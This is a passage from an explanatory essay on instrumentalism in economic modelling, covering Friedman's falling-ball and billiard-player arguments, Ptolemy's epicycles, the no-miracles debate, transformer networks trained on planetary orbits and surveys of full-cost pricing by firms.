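# Instrumentalism in economic modelling and the argument that unrealistic models predict well only by accident

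## What instrumentalism says, and the charge that unrealistic models succeed by accident

Instrumentalism is the view that scientific theories are tools for prediction, and that scientists should judge them only by how well they predict. Its main rival, scientific realism, is the view that science aims at theories that are true or nearly true, and that lasting success is evidence of truth. Realists and instrumentalists differ more in what they want from a theory than in which theories they will use. The philosopher Hausman points out in *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007) that realists have no reason to discard a refuted theory that still gives useful answers, and that instrumentalists don't object to theorising. Instrumentalists want a theory only to help them anticipate and control events.

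This dispute matters especially to economists because they reason with models, which are simplified and usually mathematical descriptions of part of an economy. Many of the models' assumptions are plainly false, such as that buyers have perfect information, that goods can be divided into infinitely small amounts, and that firms pursue only profit. Governments, companies and trade unions nonetheless pay thousands of economists to estimate the effects of policies. Defenders of such models hold that false assumptions do no harm if the predictions are accurate. Critics reply that a model with many false assumptions can predict well only by accident, and that its predictions will fail when conditions change.

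### Friedman's thesis and the falling ball

The best-known defence of unrealistic models is the American economist Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", which Hausman reprints. Friedman held that the goal of a positive science (one that studies what is, rather than what ought to be) is a theory that gives valid predictions about things nobody has yet observed. These can include past events. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, a search of the records can support or contradict it. In his view, the only relevant test of a theory is to compare its predictions with experience, and checking whether its assumptions are true is not a further test. He argued that an important theory explains much by little, so it leaves out nearly everything about the circumstances and its assumptions are false as descriptions. He wrote that "the more significant the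 theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Friedman thought economists should ask whether assumptions are good enough approximations for the purpose in hand, which they can judge only by testing the theory's predictions.

Friedman's leading example is the physics formula for a falling body. A body that falls from rest in a vacuum covers the distance s = ½gt², where t is the time in seconds and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula predicts that a fall from a 64-foot roof takes two seconds. It ignores the air, which at sea level exerts a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. The prediction is still very close for a compact ball, but it is badly wrong for a feather.

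Friedman thought it foolish to ask, by itself, whether an air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is close enough to zero. The same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, and nobody can call such a number large or small without something to compare it with. We learn that the ball behaves as if it were falling in a vacuum, and that the feather does not, by seeing where the formula works. Economists make the same kind of claim when they say that people and firms behave as if an assumption were true of them, whether or not it is.

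A ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet supports Friedman's case better than the feather does. The air up there is thinner, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth than it was on the roof, yet the formula is less accurate. It predicts that the ball takes 25 seconds to fall the first 10,000 feet and is then moving at 800 feet per second and still accelerating, whereas a real ball reaches a top speed well before it hits the ground. Friedman concluded that a theory must include a statement of the circumstances in which it works and the size of its errors in each. How much error is too much depends on how well rival theories do and on the resources needed to use a more accurate one.

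The economist Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, thought that Friedman's example of falling bodies persuades for a reason Friedman passed over. Readers already know that air slows a feather and barely slows a ball, and physicists have general laws that give the size of the error in both cases. If the feather and the ball were replaced by x and y, there would be no ground for Friedman's verdict that the law is sound and the feather merely a bad case for it. A false prediction would be just as good a reason to suspect the law. Friedman did mention that physicists have a more general theory of falling bodies, but that rather helps Melitz. People know why the false assumption does no harm in free fall, and they did not learn this only from seeing the ball land on time.

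Philosophers disagree about whether Friedman was an instrumentalist. Hausman calls Friedman's essay narrowly instrumentalist. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, traces this reading to a 1963 commentary by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, and adds that Friedman's instrumentalism is unusual because the standard instrumentalist cares about every observable prediction of a theory, while Friedman counted only predictions about the phenomena the theory is designed to explain. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds enough in the essay to support a realist reading. Friedman wrote there that a theory typically asserts that some forces matter for a class of phenomena and others do not, and such an assertion is true or false. Economists may be closer to this realist position than they admit, since a thorough instrumentalist would drop any assumptions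 for others that predicted better. Keen, in *Friedman and assumptions in economics*, observes that economists keep returning to the same few assumptions about rational consumers and profit-maximising firms, and concludes that they believe these assumptions capture something essential.

### What an assumption is for

Part of the trouble is that "unrealistic" can mean either incomplete or false. An account of the wheat market is incomplete if it leaves out the colour of the traders' eyes, and false if it has them doing things that no trader does. Mäki accuses Friedman of confusing the two, so that anyone who objects to a false assumption seems to be demanding an endless list of facts. *A plea for realistic assumptions in economic modelling* (Ivarola, 2018) reports that Nagel had drawn a similar line, objecting to false assumptions but not to abstractions or incomplete descriptions. Melitz pointed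 out that leaving out a fact commits us to the view that it does not matter, which is different from assuming that it does not exist.

The philosopher Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, sorted assumptions by their role. A *negligibility assumption* states that some factor has no detectable effect on the phenomenon in question. Read this way, "assume a vacuum" means that air makes no noticeable difference to a falling ball, which is true. A *domain assumption* states where the theory applies, so the same phrase means that the formula for falling bodies holds in a vacuum and should not be used for a feather falling through air. A *heuristic assumption* is a temporary simplification. The physicist first works out the fall without air, then adds air, and only then compares the answer with a real fall.

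Musgrave argued that Friedman's dictum about significant theories is false for all three kinds of assumption. If a negligibility assumption is false, the omitted factor does matter, and the theory is worse for it. If a domain assumption is true nowhere, the theory applies to nothing. The theorist means to withdraw a heuristic assumption anyway, so its falsity adds nothing to the finished theory.

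He also conjectured that one kind of assumption turns into another under criticism without anybody noticing. For example, a physicist might claim that air makes no difference to falling bodies. When a critic drops a feather, the physicist replies that the formula was only ever for bodies in a vacuum. When the critic points out that nothing in the street falls in a vacuum, the physicist replies that the vacuum was a first step and that air will be added later. The physicist still says "assume a vacuum", but a bold prediction about falling bodies has become only a promise to account for air.

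Friedman held that a theory should be judged only on the phenomena it is designed to explain. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that laying down postulates and then exempting some of their implications from testing is a curiously roundabout way of stating a theory, and that it leaves the reader with no understanding of the reasons for the exemptions. Vienneau (2007) transcribes the passage in *Koopmans On Friedman's Claimed Methodology*. Melitz added that if economists could pinpoint the implications they did not intend, they could stop asserting them.

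### The accident argument

The charge of accident starts from a point of elementary logic, that a valid argument can reach a true conclusion from false premises. The false premises that whales are fish and that fish are mammals, for example, together imply that whales are mammals. In a similar example from Melitz, the statement that all animals can fly is false, but it correctly implies that winged animals can, in a wide variety of circumstances.

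1. False premises can yield a true conclusion, so a true prediction does not vouch for the premises behind it.
2. When a model with false premises predicts correctly, its errors must have been harmless to that prediction, or they must have cancelled one another.
3. Whether errors cancel depends on the conditions of the time.
4. Past success therefore gives no reason, by itself, to expect success once those conditions change.

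An invented example shows how errors can cancel. Suppose that households in a small country spend 95 billion a year and foreigners buy 25 billion of its exports. A forecaster's model puts household spending at 100 and exports at 20, so its total of 120 is exactly right. Then a foreign tariff halves exports, and the forecaster correctly predicts the halving. The model now gives 100 plus 10, or 110, while the true total is 95 plus 12.5, or 107.5. The model is no worse than before, but its errors no longer cancel, because the tariff halved the error in exports and left the error in household spending unchanged. Economists call a lasting change in the conditions, policies or behaviour that produced a model's data a regime shift. In the sense the critics' argument requires, success is accidental when no underlying cause would keep the predictions accurate through such a change.

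But the critics' argument does not show that unrealistic models predict well only by accident, because an error can be harmless for a reason. Air hardly slows a ball dropped from a roof because the ball is heavy for its size and the fall is short, and this will hold in other places and years. Anyone who knows the reason also knows roughly where the model will stop predicting well.

In print, critics have mostly made a weaker claim than that unrealistic models predict well only by accident. Koopmans, for example, asked modellers to explain such success, but he did not call unexplained success an accident. Before economists accept that a discrepancy between a postulate and observed behaviour leaves the predictions unharmed, he wrote, "we need to understand the reason why these discrepancies do not matter". He thought this especially important in economics, where chances to check a prediction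 are scarce and the outcome of the check often remains uncertain.

Melitz comes closer by separating *auxiliary* assumptions, which describe the conditions of a test, from *generative* assumptions, from which the economist derives the hypothesis. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, every test result carries less weight, whether favourable or not, because the test itself may have been a bad one. If the generative assumptions are false, some of their consequences must be false too, and the hypothesis may be partly false as a result. It may then fail in the future, whatever its record. But it may also contain none of that falsehood, and Melitz allowed that a hypothesis derived from false assumptions can predict very well and deserve a good deal of credence. Evidence against the assumptions makes the hypothesis less probable but does not settle whether it is true. This claim is more modest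 than the slogan and much easier to defend.

Ivarola, a recent critic, stresses that conditions change. Economic variables are linked by people's actions, which depend on how people interpret the signals around them and what they expect, so a regularity in past data may not last. This is surely right, but it counts against every model fitted to the past, including those with realistic assumptions. Ivarola's remedy is to choose models by how closely their main assumptions resemble the part of the world in question, and he shows that economists can make this comparison without waiting for the predictions. Similarly, a barometer can show that air pressure is closer to 15 pounds per square inch than to zero without anyone dropping a ball. Friedman's example of a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet is a problem for this remedy. A barometer would show that the vacuum assumption is closer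 to the truth at that height than at street level, yet the formula fails for the ball dropped from the aeroplane and works at street level. Measuring how far an assumption is from the truth therefore doesn't show how much the inaccuracy matters for the prediction.

In *Mainstream economics*, Syll (2023) writes that, for a realist, a theory's usefulness is no coincidence, because it depends on the nature of the thing the theory describes. He also separates harmless simplifications from restrictive ones, which decisively affect what follows in the model, and holds that a model with restrictive simplifications cannot adequately explain or predict real events. But if usefulness always has a source in the world, then so does the usefulness of a model with false assumptions. Anyone who accepts Syll's remark about coincidence ought to hesitate before saying that unrealistic models predict well only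 by accident, and critics of a useful but unrealistic model should find the source of its usefulness.

### Lucky survivors

Sometimes a model's predictive success has no underlying source. Friedman himself pointed out that observations are finite in number and possible hypotheses infinite, so if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do. Some of those will fit by luck, and simple arithmetic shows how much success luck alone can produce.

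If 1,000 unsound models each have a one in ten chance of passing any given test by chance, and one sound model always passes, then about 100 of the unsound models will pass the first test, about ten will also pass the second, and about one will pass all three. Someone who picks one of the 1,001 models at random and sees it pass all three tests should therefore think it equally likely to be sound or unsound. Despite this record, its chance of passing a fourth test is only 55 per cent, the average of certainty if it is sound and one in ten if it is not.

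Friedman's answer was to attach great confidence only to a hypothesis that has survived many opportunities for contradiction. More tests quickly reduce the number of unsound survivors. The expected number after k tests is 1,000 × 0.1ᵏ, so a fourth pass raises the chance that the model is sound to about 91 per cent, and a sixth to 99.9. But economists seldom get six clean tests, and Friedman admitted that evidence in social science is complex and indirect and that failed hypotheses are weeded out slowly. The number of candidates also matters. A researcher who tries a million unsound models should expect about 1,000 of them to pass three tests, and a reader who sees only the winner cannot allow for the rest.

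The arithmetic also assumes that every test gives an unsound model a new chance to fail. If the pool also included ten models whose errors cancel under present conditions, as they do in the forecast of spending and exports, those models would pass every test held before the tariff. Repeated testing removes models that pass by luck, but it would not remove these. To identify them, an economist needs either a test under different conditions or an explanation of why the model works.

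Such an account has to include a cause. The omitted factor may be too weak to matter, as with the ball. Or some process unrelated to the assumptions may produce the predicted result, as when competition drives out firms that fail to maximize profit, whether or not any manager has calculated the maximum. Even cancelling errors can have a cause. A surveyor with a stretched tape gets every length wrong but every ratio of lengths right, on any site, because the stretch changes all the measurements in the same proportion.

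When a model has predicted well from false assumptions, we need to know what kept its errors small and whether that was still at work after conditions changed. A failure after the change does not by itself show that the earlier success was an accident. The formula for free fall works for a ball dropped from a roof but breaks down for one dropped from 30,000 feet, and we don't conclude from this that it worked from the roof by luck.

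## Planetary orbits and accurate predictions from wrong theories

For some fourteen centuries astronomers predicted the positions of the planets from a theory in which the Moon, the Sun and the planets circle a stationary Earth. Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria, set out the theory around AD 150 in a treatise now called the *Almagest*. Philosophers keep returning to this case because the theory's predictions were nearly right even though it was badly wrong about the arrangement of the heavens.

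### Circles on circles

Mars mostly drifts eastward against the stars. Every two years or so it slows down, moves backwards for about ten weeks and then resumes its course. A planet on a single circle around the Earth would never turn back, so Greek astronomers put the planet on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travelled round a large circle, the *deferent*. When the planet passes through the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, it moves backwards faster than the epicycle moves forwards, and it appears from the Earth to reverse.

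Planets also travel at uneven speeds. To allow for this, Ptolemy placed the Earth slightly off the deferent's centre and made the epicycle move at a steady rate as seen from the *equant*, a point the same distance from the centre on the opposite side. Linton reports in *From Eudoxus to Einstein* that this device gives positions along the zodiac within 10 arcminutes of modern theory, about a third of the width of the full moon.

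Ptolemy's model worked for a reason he did not know. We can find the direction from the Earth to Mars by drawing a line from the Earth to the Sun and then another from the Sun to Mars. Each line sweeps out something close to a circle, and the result is the same whichever we draw first. If we draw Mars's circle first and centre it on a motionless Earth, it becomes Ptolemy's deferent, and the Earth's yearly circle becomes the epicycle. Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle of radius 39.5 on a deferent of radius 60, a ratio of 0.658. The Earth's distance from the Sun is 0.656 times Mars's. For Jupiter both ratios are 0.192, and for Saturn they differ by about 4 per cent.

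So Ptolemy's accurate predictions of the planets' directions were not an accident. His circles stood for real motions, which continued after his death. But he put the slow drift of the stars' longitudes at one degree per century, when the true rate is one degree in 72 years, so a longitude calculated from his rate was almost four degrees out after 1,000 years. When later astronomers measured the drift more accurately, many concluded that its speed varied.

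Ptolemy used one epicycle for each planet, but an astronomer can add a second that rides on the first, and a third that rides on the second. The philosopher Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), worked out how far this can go. If a complex number z = x + iy stands for a point in the plane, then a planet on n circles has the position

z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt),

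where the size of each a is the radius of a circle and each k is its speed of rotation, negative if it turns the other way. Suppose that a planet repeats its path, and that the path is an unbroken curve of finite length. By a standard theorem about such sums, a finite number of circles will then keep the calculated planet as close as we like to the real one at every moment.

One of Hanson's examples is a planet that moves around a square. If it moves at constant speed and the first circle has a radius of 1, the second needs a radius of 1/9 and turns three times as fast in the opposite direction. The third needs a radius of 1/25 and turns five times as fast in the original direction, and so on through the odd numbers. With four circles the planet misses each corner by about 5 per cent of the distance from the centre to the corner, and with twenty by about 1 per cent.

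Enough circles can reproduce almost any repeating path, so a close fit is no evidence that planets move on circles. Anyone who keeps adding circles will also end up fitting the errors in the old observations. Ptolemy's success was more significant because he used so few circles. Hanson's proof also means that astronomers did not have to give up circles for mathematical reasons alone. According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), one or two extra epicycles would have made the circular models of the sixteenth century as accurate as Tycho Brahe's observations, the best made before the telescope.

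### The Moon's size and the phases of Venus

Ptolemy's lunar theory got the Moon's direction roughly right but its distance wrong. The model he inherited worked at new and full moon but failed at half moon, when the Moon strays furthest from its average position. He brought the Moon's epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, so that the same circle looked bigger and the Moon's swing to either side grew from about 5 degrees to nearly 8. This roughly fixed the direction, but as Linton points out, it also implied that the Moon is 1.9 times as far away at its farthest as at its nearest. A half moon should therefore sometimes look almost twice as wide as a full one. The Moon's apparent width actually varies by 14 per cent, and the absence of any doubling is visible to the naked eye.

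For Venus the error took longer to show. Ptolemy placed its epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, with the centre always on the line joining them. The sunlit side of Venus would then always face mostly away from the Earth, so we would never see more than a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, from a small, nearly full disc to a large crescent, as it must if it circles the Sun.

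Records of Venus's direction could not show that Ptolemy had put the planet in the wrong place, because doubling every distance in his model of Venus would leave every predicted direction unchanged. The old tables predicted its direction as well after 1610 as before. The theory failed because Galileo could now use a telescope to test a different prediction, the phases of Venus.

### Saving the appearances

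Copernicus's 1543 book, which put the Sun at the centre, appeared with an unsigned instrumentalist preface by Andreas Osiander, the Lutheran theologian who saw it through the press. Osiander argued that the book's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, so long as calculations from them agree with the observations. To show that astronomers already used false hypotheses, he cited the epicycle of Venus, which implies that the planet looks more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest. He thought all experience contradicted this. The disc of Venus actually grows more than sixfold, but it is too small for the naked eye to judge. The implication he thought absurd was roughly correct, and someone who regarded the epicycle as only a calculating device would have had no reason to check it.

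Cardinal Robert Bellarmine made a similar argument in 1615, in a letter to a defender of Copernicus. He wrote that astronomers were free to suppose that the Earth moves, because this accounts for the appearances better than the old circles do, but that this did not prove that it moves. Bellarmine had theological reasons for insisting on the difference, but his logic holds without them. In *To Save the Phenomena*, his 1908 history of the question, the French physicist Duhem judged that Osiander and Bellarmine had been right about the logic, rather than Kepler and Galileo.

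This is hard to fault as logic, but it is poor advice, and Ptolemy himself did not follow it. He treated his circles as geometry in the *Almagest*, but in a later work he assumed that the mechanisms exist in the heavens and used them to calculate the size of the universe. Friedman's rule is that a theory should be judged only by the phenomena it is designed to explain. Ptolemy designed his lunar model to predict the Moon's direction, so under this rule the Moon's apparent size would not have counted against the model, even though its apparent size was the best evidence anyone had that the mechanism was wrong.

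### Whether success is evidence of truth

Realists think that the right kind of success shows more than that a theory fits the observations. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". According to this *no-miracles argument*, a theory that was wrong about everything would make true predictions only by a fantastic coincidence, so the best explanation of a theory's success is that it is true or nearly true. Critics who say that unrealistic economic models predict well only by accident reverse the argument, reasoning from a model's lack of realism to the conclusion that its success is a coincidence.

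The cosmologist Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, endorses the argument but is careful about which successes count. Astronomers can calculate the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists can calculate it from laboratory experiments on electricity and magnetism. These two very different methods agree, which is a much stronger check than agreement reached by adjusting a parameter. Peebles grants that Ptolemy's system predicts the angles of planets remarkably well, but it doesn't explain how an apple falls, whereas Newton's theory covers apples, tides and planets. He also allows that a single success may be accidental, or may come from trying many theories until one fits, like the lucky survivors among the thousand unsound models.

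Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered Putnam with a list of theories that were successful in their day but false. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of burning, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Some of these are weak examples, since physicians who believed in the four humours made few accurate predictions. Realists therefore often restrict their argument to theories that predicted something new.

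The restriction removes some theories from Laudan's list, but not all of them. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as a wave in the ether to a prize competition in Paris. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, deduced from it that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, even though the ether that Fresnel's theory assumed does not exist.

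Realists reply that the true parts of a false theory explain its success. Fresnel's calculation depended on light behaving as a wave whose crests and troughs add up or cancel, which it does, and not on what the wave travelled through. Sceptics object that realists pick out these parts afterwards, by looking for whatever survives in the current theory. If so, we can't use the reply to decide which parts of our own theories to trust.

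The objection is fair in general, but it applies only partly to Ptolemy. In his models of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the average position of the Sun. For Mercury and Venus, the centre of the epicycle moves around the Earth at the same average rate as the Sun. The theory doesn't explain why all five planets' motions are linked to the Sun's. A careful reader of the *Almagest* could have suspected, long before Copernicus, that this yearly motion corresponded to something real.

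Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), take up a different objection, which the philosopher Colin Howson had raised before them. Suppose that true theories always succeed, that false ones succeed with probability e, and that a share p of all candidate theories is true. The probability that a successful theory is true is then

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

If e is 5 per cent, this comes to 95 per cent when half the candidates are true, and to 2 per cent when one in a thousand is. Putnam's argument gives a reason to think e is small, but no value for p, the *base rate*, which nobody knows. Laudan's argument has the same gap, because a large enough stock of false theories will produce many successful ones even if success is a good guide to truth. Magnus and Callender use this to explain why the two sides talk past each other. They doubt that any argument about science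 as a whole can settle the matter, which leaves arguments about particular theories.

Realists have two answers. Devitt (2019), in *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, replies that the argument defends only well-established theories, so the base rate among all candidates is irrelevant. Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, rebuild the argument around how often theories in a field succeed. If half of them succeed, and true theories always succeed while false ones do so only 5 per cent of the time, then about 47 per cent of the candidates must be true, and a successful theory has about a 95 per cent chance of being true. This works only if failures are counted accurately, which is difficult because failed theories leave few records.

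The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave another explanation of success in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Scientists discard theories that fail, so the theories we still have are successful ones, just as the mice alive today run from cats because the mice that did not run are dead. This explains why our theories as a group have good records, but not why any one of them has a good record or why it should keep it. If selection were the only explanation, a theory's success should fade as new tests come in.

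Van Fraassen's own position, *constructive empiricism*, is that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, which means that everything they imply about observable things, past, present and future, is true. Accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate. Unlike many instrumentalists, he takes statements about electrons literally, as true or false, but holds that scientists need not believe them. This does little to defend an economist's false assumptions. Ptolemy's lunar model is not empirically adequate, because it is wrong about the Moon's apparent width, which is observable. The way managers set prices is observable too, so a theory that is false about it fails van Fraassen's standard however well it predicts the prices.

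### A neural network trained on orbits

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses early in the seventeenth century, and his predictions were very accurate. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

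They simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with a sun and up to ten planets, and left out the planets' slight pull on one another. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts the planets don't move.

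The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network to predict forces, meaning that they trained it further on a small amount of data for this new task. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our eight planets, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and had a computer search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of the test data produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance.

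The task was possible. When Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that looked up the two most similar cases by their true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two known forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also tested three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a small version of the task without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but those models are now well out of date.

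Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning wiped out what the network had learned. They repeated the experiment and also fitted a linear formula to predict force from the internal activity of a trained network that they had not fine-tuned. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, against 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear formula applied to the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the network. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, which the researchers think led the network to discard speed and distance. The result weakens the claim that the network had learned nothing about force. But Vafa and colleagues had already warned that researchers can often extract a quantity from a network that does not use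 it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead. The original network sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this badly. They fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

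The network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly in its internal activity (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network given only two encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two successive positions determine a planet's place and velocity, which for a given star are enough to calculate the next step with Newton's law. The network that encoded the ellipse better made better long-range predictions, because small errors affect a curve through many points less than they affect a step-by-step calculation. Anyone who judged the two networks by these predictions alone would have chosen Kepler over Newton. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this.

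*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of about the original size that were also trained to calculate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Averaged over five training runs, this reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. Forces remained harder to predict. The researchers scored the predicted direction of the force from −1 to 1, with 1 for an arrow that always pointed at the star. Their best variant, which had learned to predict how its own internal activity changes as the planet moves, scored 0.54, against 0.34 for the plain network. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores were 0.41 and 0.27.

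Vafa's network did not predict orbits well by accident either. In a simulation where planets do not pull on one another, every orbit is an ellipse, so a network that has learned to continue ellipses will predict well in any solar system of that kind. Real planets do affect one another's orbits, and by the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Astronomers used Newton's law to work out from the deviation where an unseen planet must be, and they found Neptune in 1846. A network trained only on undisturbed ellipses would have predicted Uranus's path incorrectly.

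## The firm that behaves as if it maximised profit

Economists can ask managers how their firms set prices, and the theory of the firm taught in the 1930s implies a definite answer. *Marginal cost* is the cost of making one more unit. *Marginal revenue* is what the firm gains by selling one more unit, minus what it loses by lowering the price of the others. As long as marginal revenue is higher than marginal cost, another unit adds to profit, so a profit-maximising firm expands until the two are equal. When economists asked managers whether they did this, most said no, and Friedman wrote his 1953 essay partly in reply.

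### What the managers said

In the best-known survey, R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch, members of a research group at Oxford, summarised interviews with 38 businessmen in 1939. *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013) reprints their account of the answers. Most of the businessmen were vague about how their sales would respond to a change in price. Many, perhaps most, made no attempt to estimate marginal cost, and the majority of those who did thought it had little or no bearing on their prices. They worked out the cost of a unit, including a share of overheads such as rent, and added a margin for profit, a rule of thumb that Hall and Hitch called *full cost*. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1939 that most businessmen thought a firm that priced by marginal cost would soon go bankrupt.

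In 1946 the American economist Richard Lester made a similar case about hiring. In theory, a firm employs fewer people when wages rise. Lester asked manufacturers in the American South what determined the size of their workforce, and they mostly named demand for their products and gave little weight to wages. He also thought it "utterly impractical" for the manager of a plant with several processes to work out marginal cost and marginal revenue for every input.

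The economist Fritz Machlup replied that Lester had mistaken a theory for a description of how managers think. A theory of overtaking on a highway would contain the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the car's acceleration, but a real driver just sizes up the situation and goes. Twenty years later, Machlup's *Theories of the Firm* (1967) stressed a limit that readers of this comparison had missed. From the theory of overtaking we can work out that fog will slow the traffic, but not how fast the traffic will move or whether a particular driver will slow down. With only a few cars on the road, even the prediction about fog may fail, because all the drivers may be confident. Machlup thought economists should expect no more from the theory of the firm, which is meant to predict how a change in conditions affects a large number of competing firms.

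The evidence for full-cost pricing was weaker than the size of the dispute suggests. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, noted that Hall and Hitch's sample was not random, and that a substantial portion of the 38 admitted that they did not follow the rule, or followed it only when demand was good. General Motors calculated a target price from its costs, but competition from other carmakers usually forced it to charge less. Most detailed studies of single industries did not find the rule in use. Newer surveys are much larger. Altomonte (2015) reports answers from more than 14,000 European firms. About 75 per cent of those that set their own prices said they add a margin to total cost.

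A manager can follow this rule and still come close to maximum profit. Suppose a workshop sells 100 − *p* tables a month at price *p*. Materials and labour cost 40 per table, and the rent is 500 a month. The owner, who has never heard of marginal cost, spreads the rent over a normal output of 25 tables, which gives a full cost of 60 per table, and adds 10 per cent to set the price.

| | Profit-maximising price | Profit | Full-cost price | Profit |
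|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70 | 400 | 66 | 384 |
| Customers want 40 more tables at every price | 90 | 2,000 | 66 | 1,424 |
| Demand as at first, but materials cost 10 more | 75 | 125 | 77 | 121 |

At first the owner earns 96 per cent of the maximum, and an economist who predicts the price by assuming that the owner maximises profit is off by only 4. When demand rises, the owner's rule still gives the same price, and the economist is off by 24. Heflebower wrote that, according to the usual theory, full-cost pricing could maximise profit "only by accident, not by design". This describes the workshop if the 10 per cent is merely a custom, but not if the owner arrived at it by watching what rivals charge and what customers will pay, and would change it if either changed. Heflebower found that firms' margins often did reflect experience of this kind.

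The last row of the table suggests a test based on prices rather than interviews. A firm that maximises profit ignores its rent when it sets a price, because its price does not affect the rent. A full-cost firm includes the rent, so a 10 per cent rise in the cost of materials raises its price by a smaller percentage when fixed costs are a larger share of its total costs. Altomonte compared American industries and found that product prices follow the prices of variable inputs significantly less closely where fixed costs are likely to matter more. However, industries with high fixed costs may differ in other ways too.

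### Leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as good a test of economic theory as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. To show that a false account of a process can still predict its results, he invented a hypothesis in which each leaf on a tree seeks as much sunlight as it can get, knows the relevant physics, and can move at once to any free position. This implies that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, but less so on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. These predictions seem to be true. Friedman did not think it mattered that leaves do not seek or know anything, because the hypothesis is only that their density is the same as if they did. He thought it succeeded because leaves grow more thickly where there is more sun.

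Friedman admitted that he did not know under what circumstances the hypothesis would hold. He expected them to depend on things like the kind of tree and the soil, not on whether leaves can move. But suppose a gardener turns a potted tree halfway round in midsummer. According to the hypothesis, the leaves will at once be densest on the new south side. In fact they will stay where they grew, because leaves cannot move, and the tree will need time to grow new ones. So the false assumption does help to show where the predictions fail, and someone who knew how leaves grow could have foreseen this failure without turning a tree.

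Friedman's next example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict very well by supposing that the player instantly calculated the best angles. He wrote that we trust this prediction because someone who could not somehow get essentially the same results would not be an expert. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and expanded every activity until marginal cost equalled marginal revenue. The billiard player may say that he "just figures it out", and the businessman may say that he prices at average cost, but Friedman thought neither answer was relevant to whether the hypothesis is true.

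Friedman gave two reasons for confidence in the hypothesis that firms behave as if they maximised profit. Competition removes firms that fall too far short of maximum profit, and economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems without the results contradicting it. He conceded that the record of these applications was scattered and hard to document.

The essay contains a contradiction, although Friedman presented it as a matter of choosing the right model. He predicted that economists would get the effect of a cigarette tax on prices broadly right if they treated the cigarette companies as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the price, all selling the same product. Under the price controls of the Second World War, the companies' costs had presumably risen while the law held their prices down. Perfect competitors would have produced less, but the companies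 produced substantially more. Friedman attributed this to each company's wish to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand. He added that economists would doubtless have recognised beforehand that the competitive model was wrong for this problem. If so, they would have done it by comparing the model's assumption that all firms sell the same product with the fact that these companies had valuable brands.

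### Whether only some predictions count

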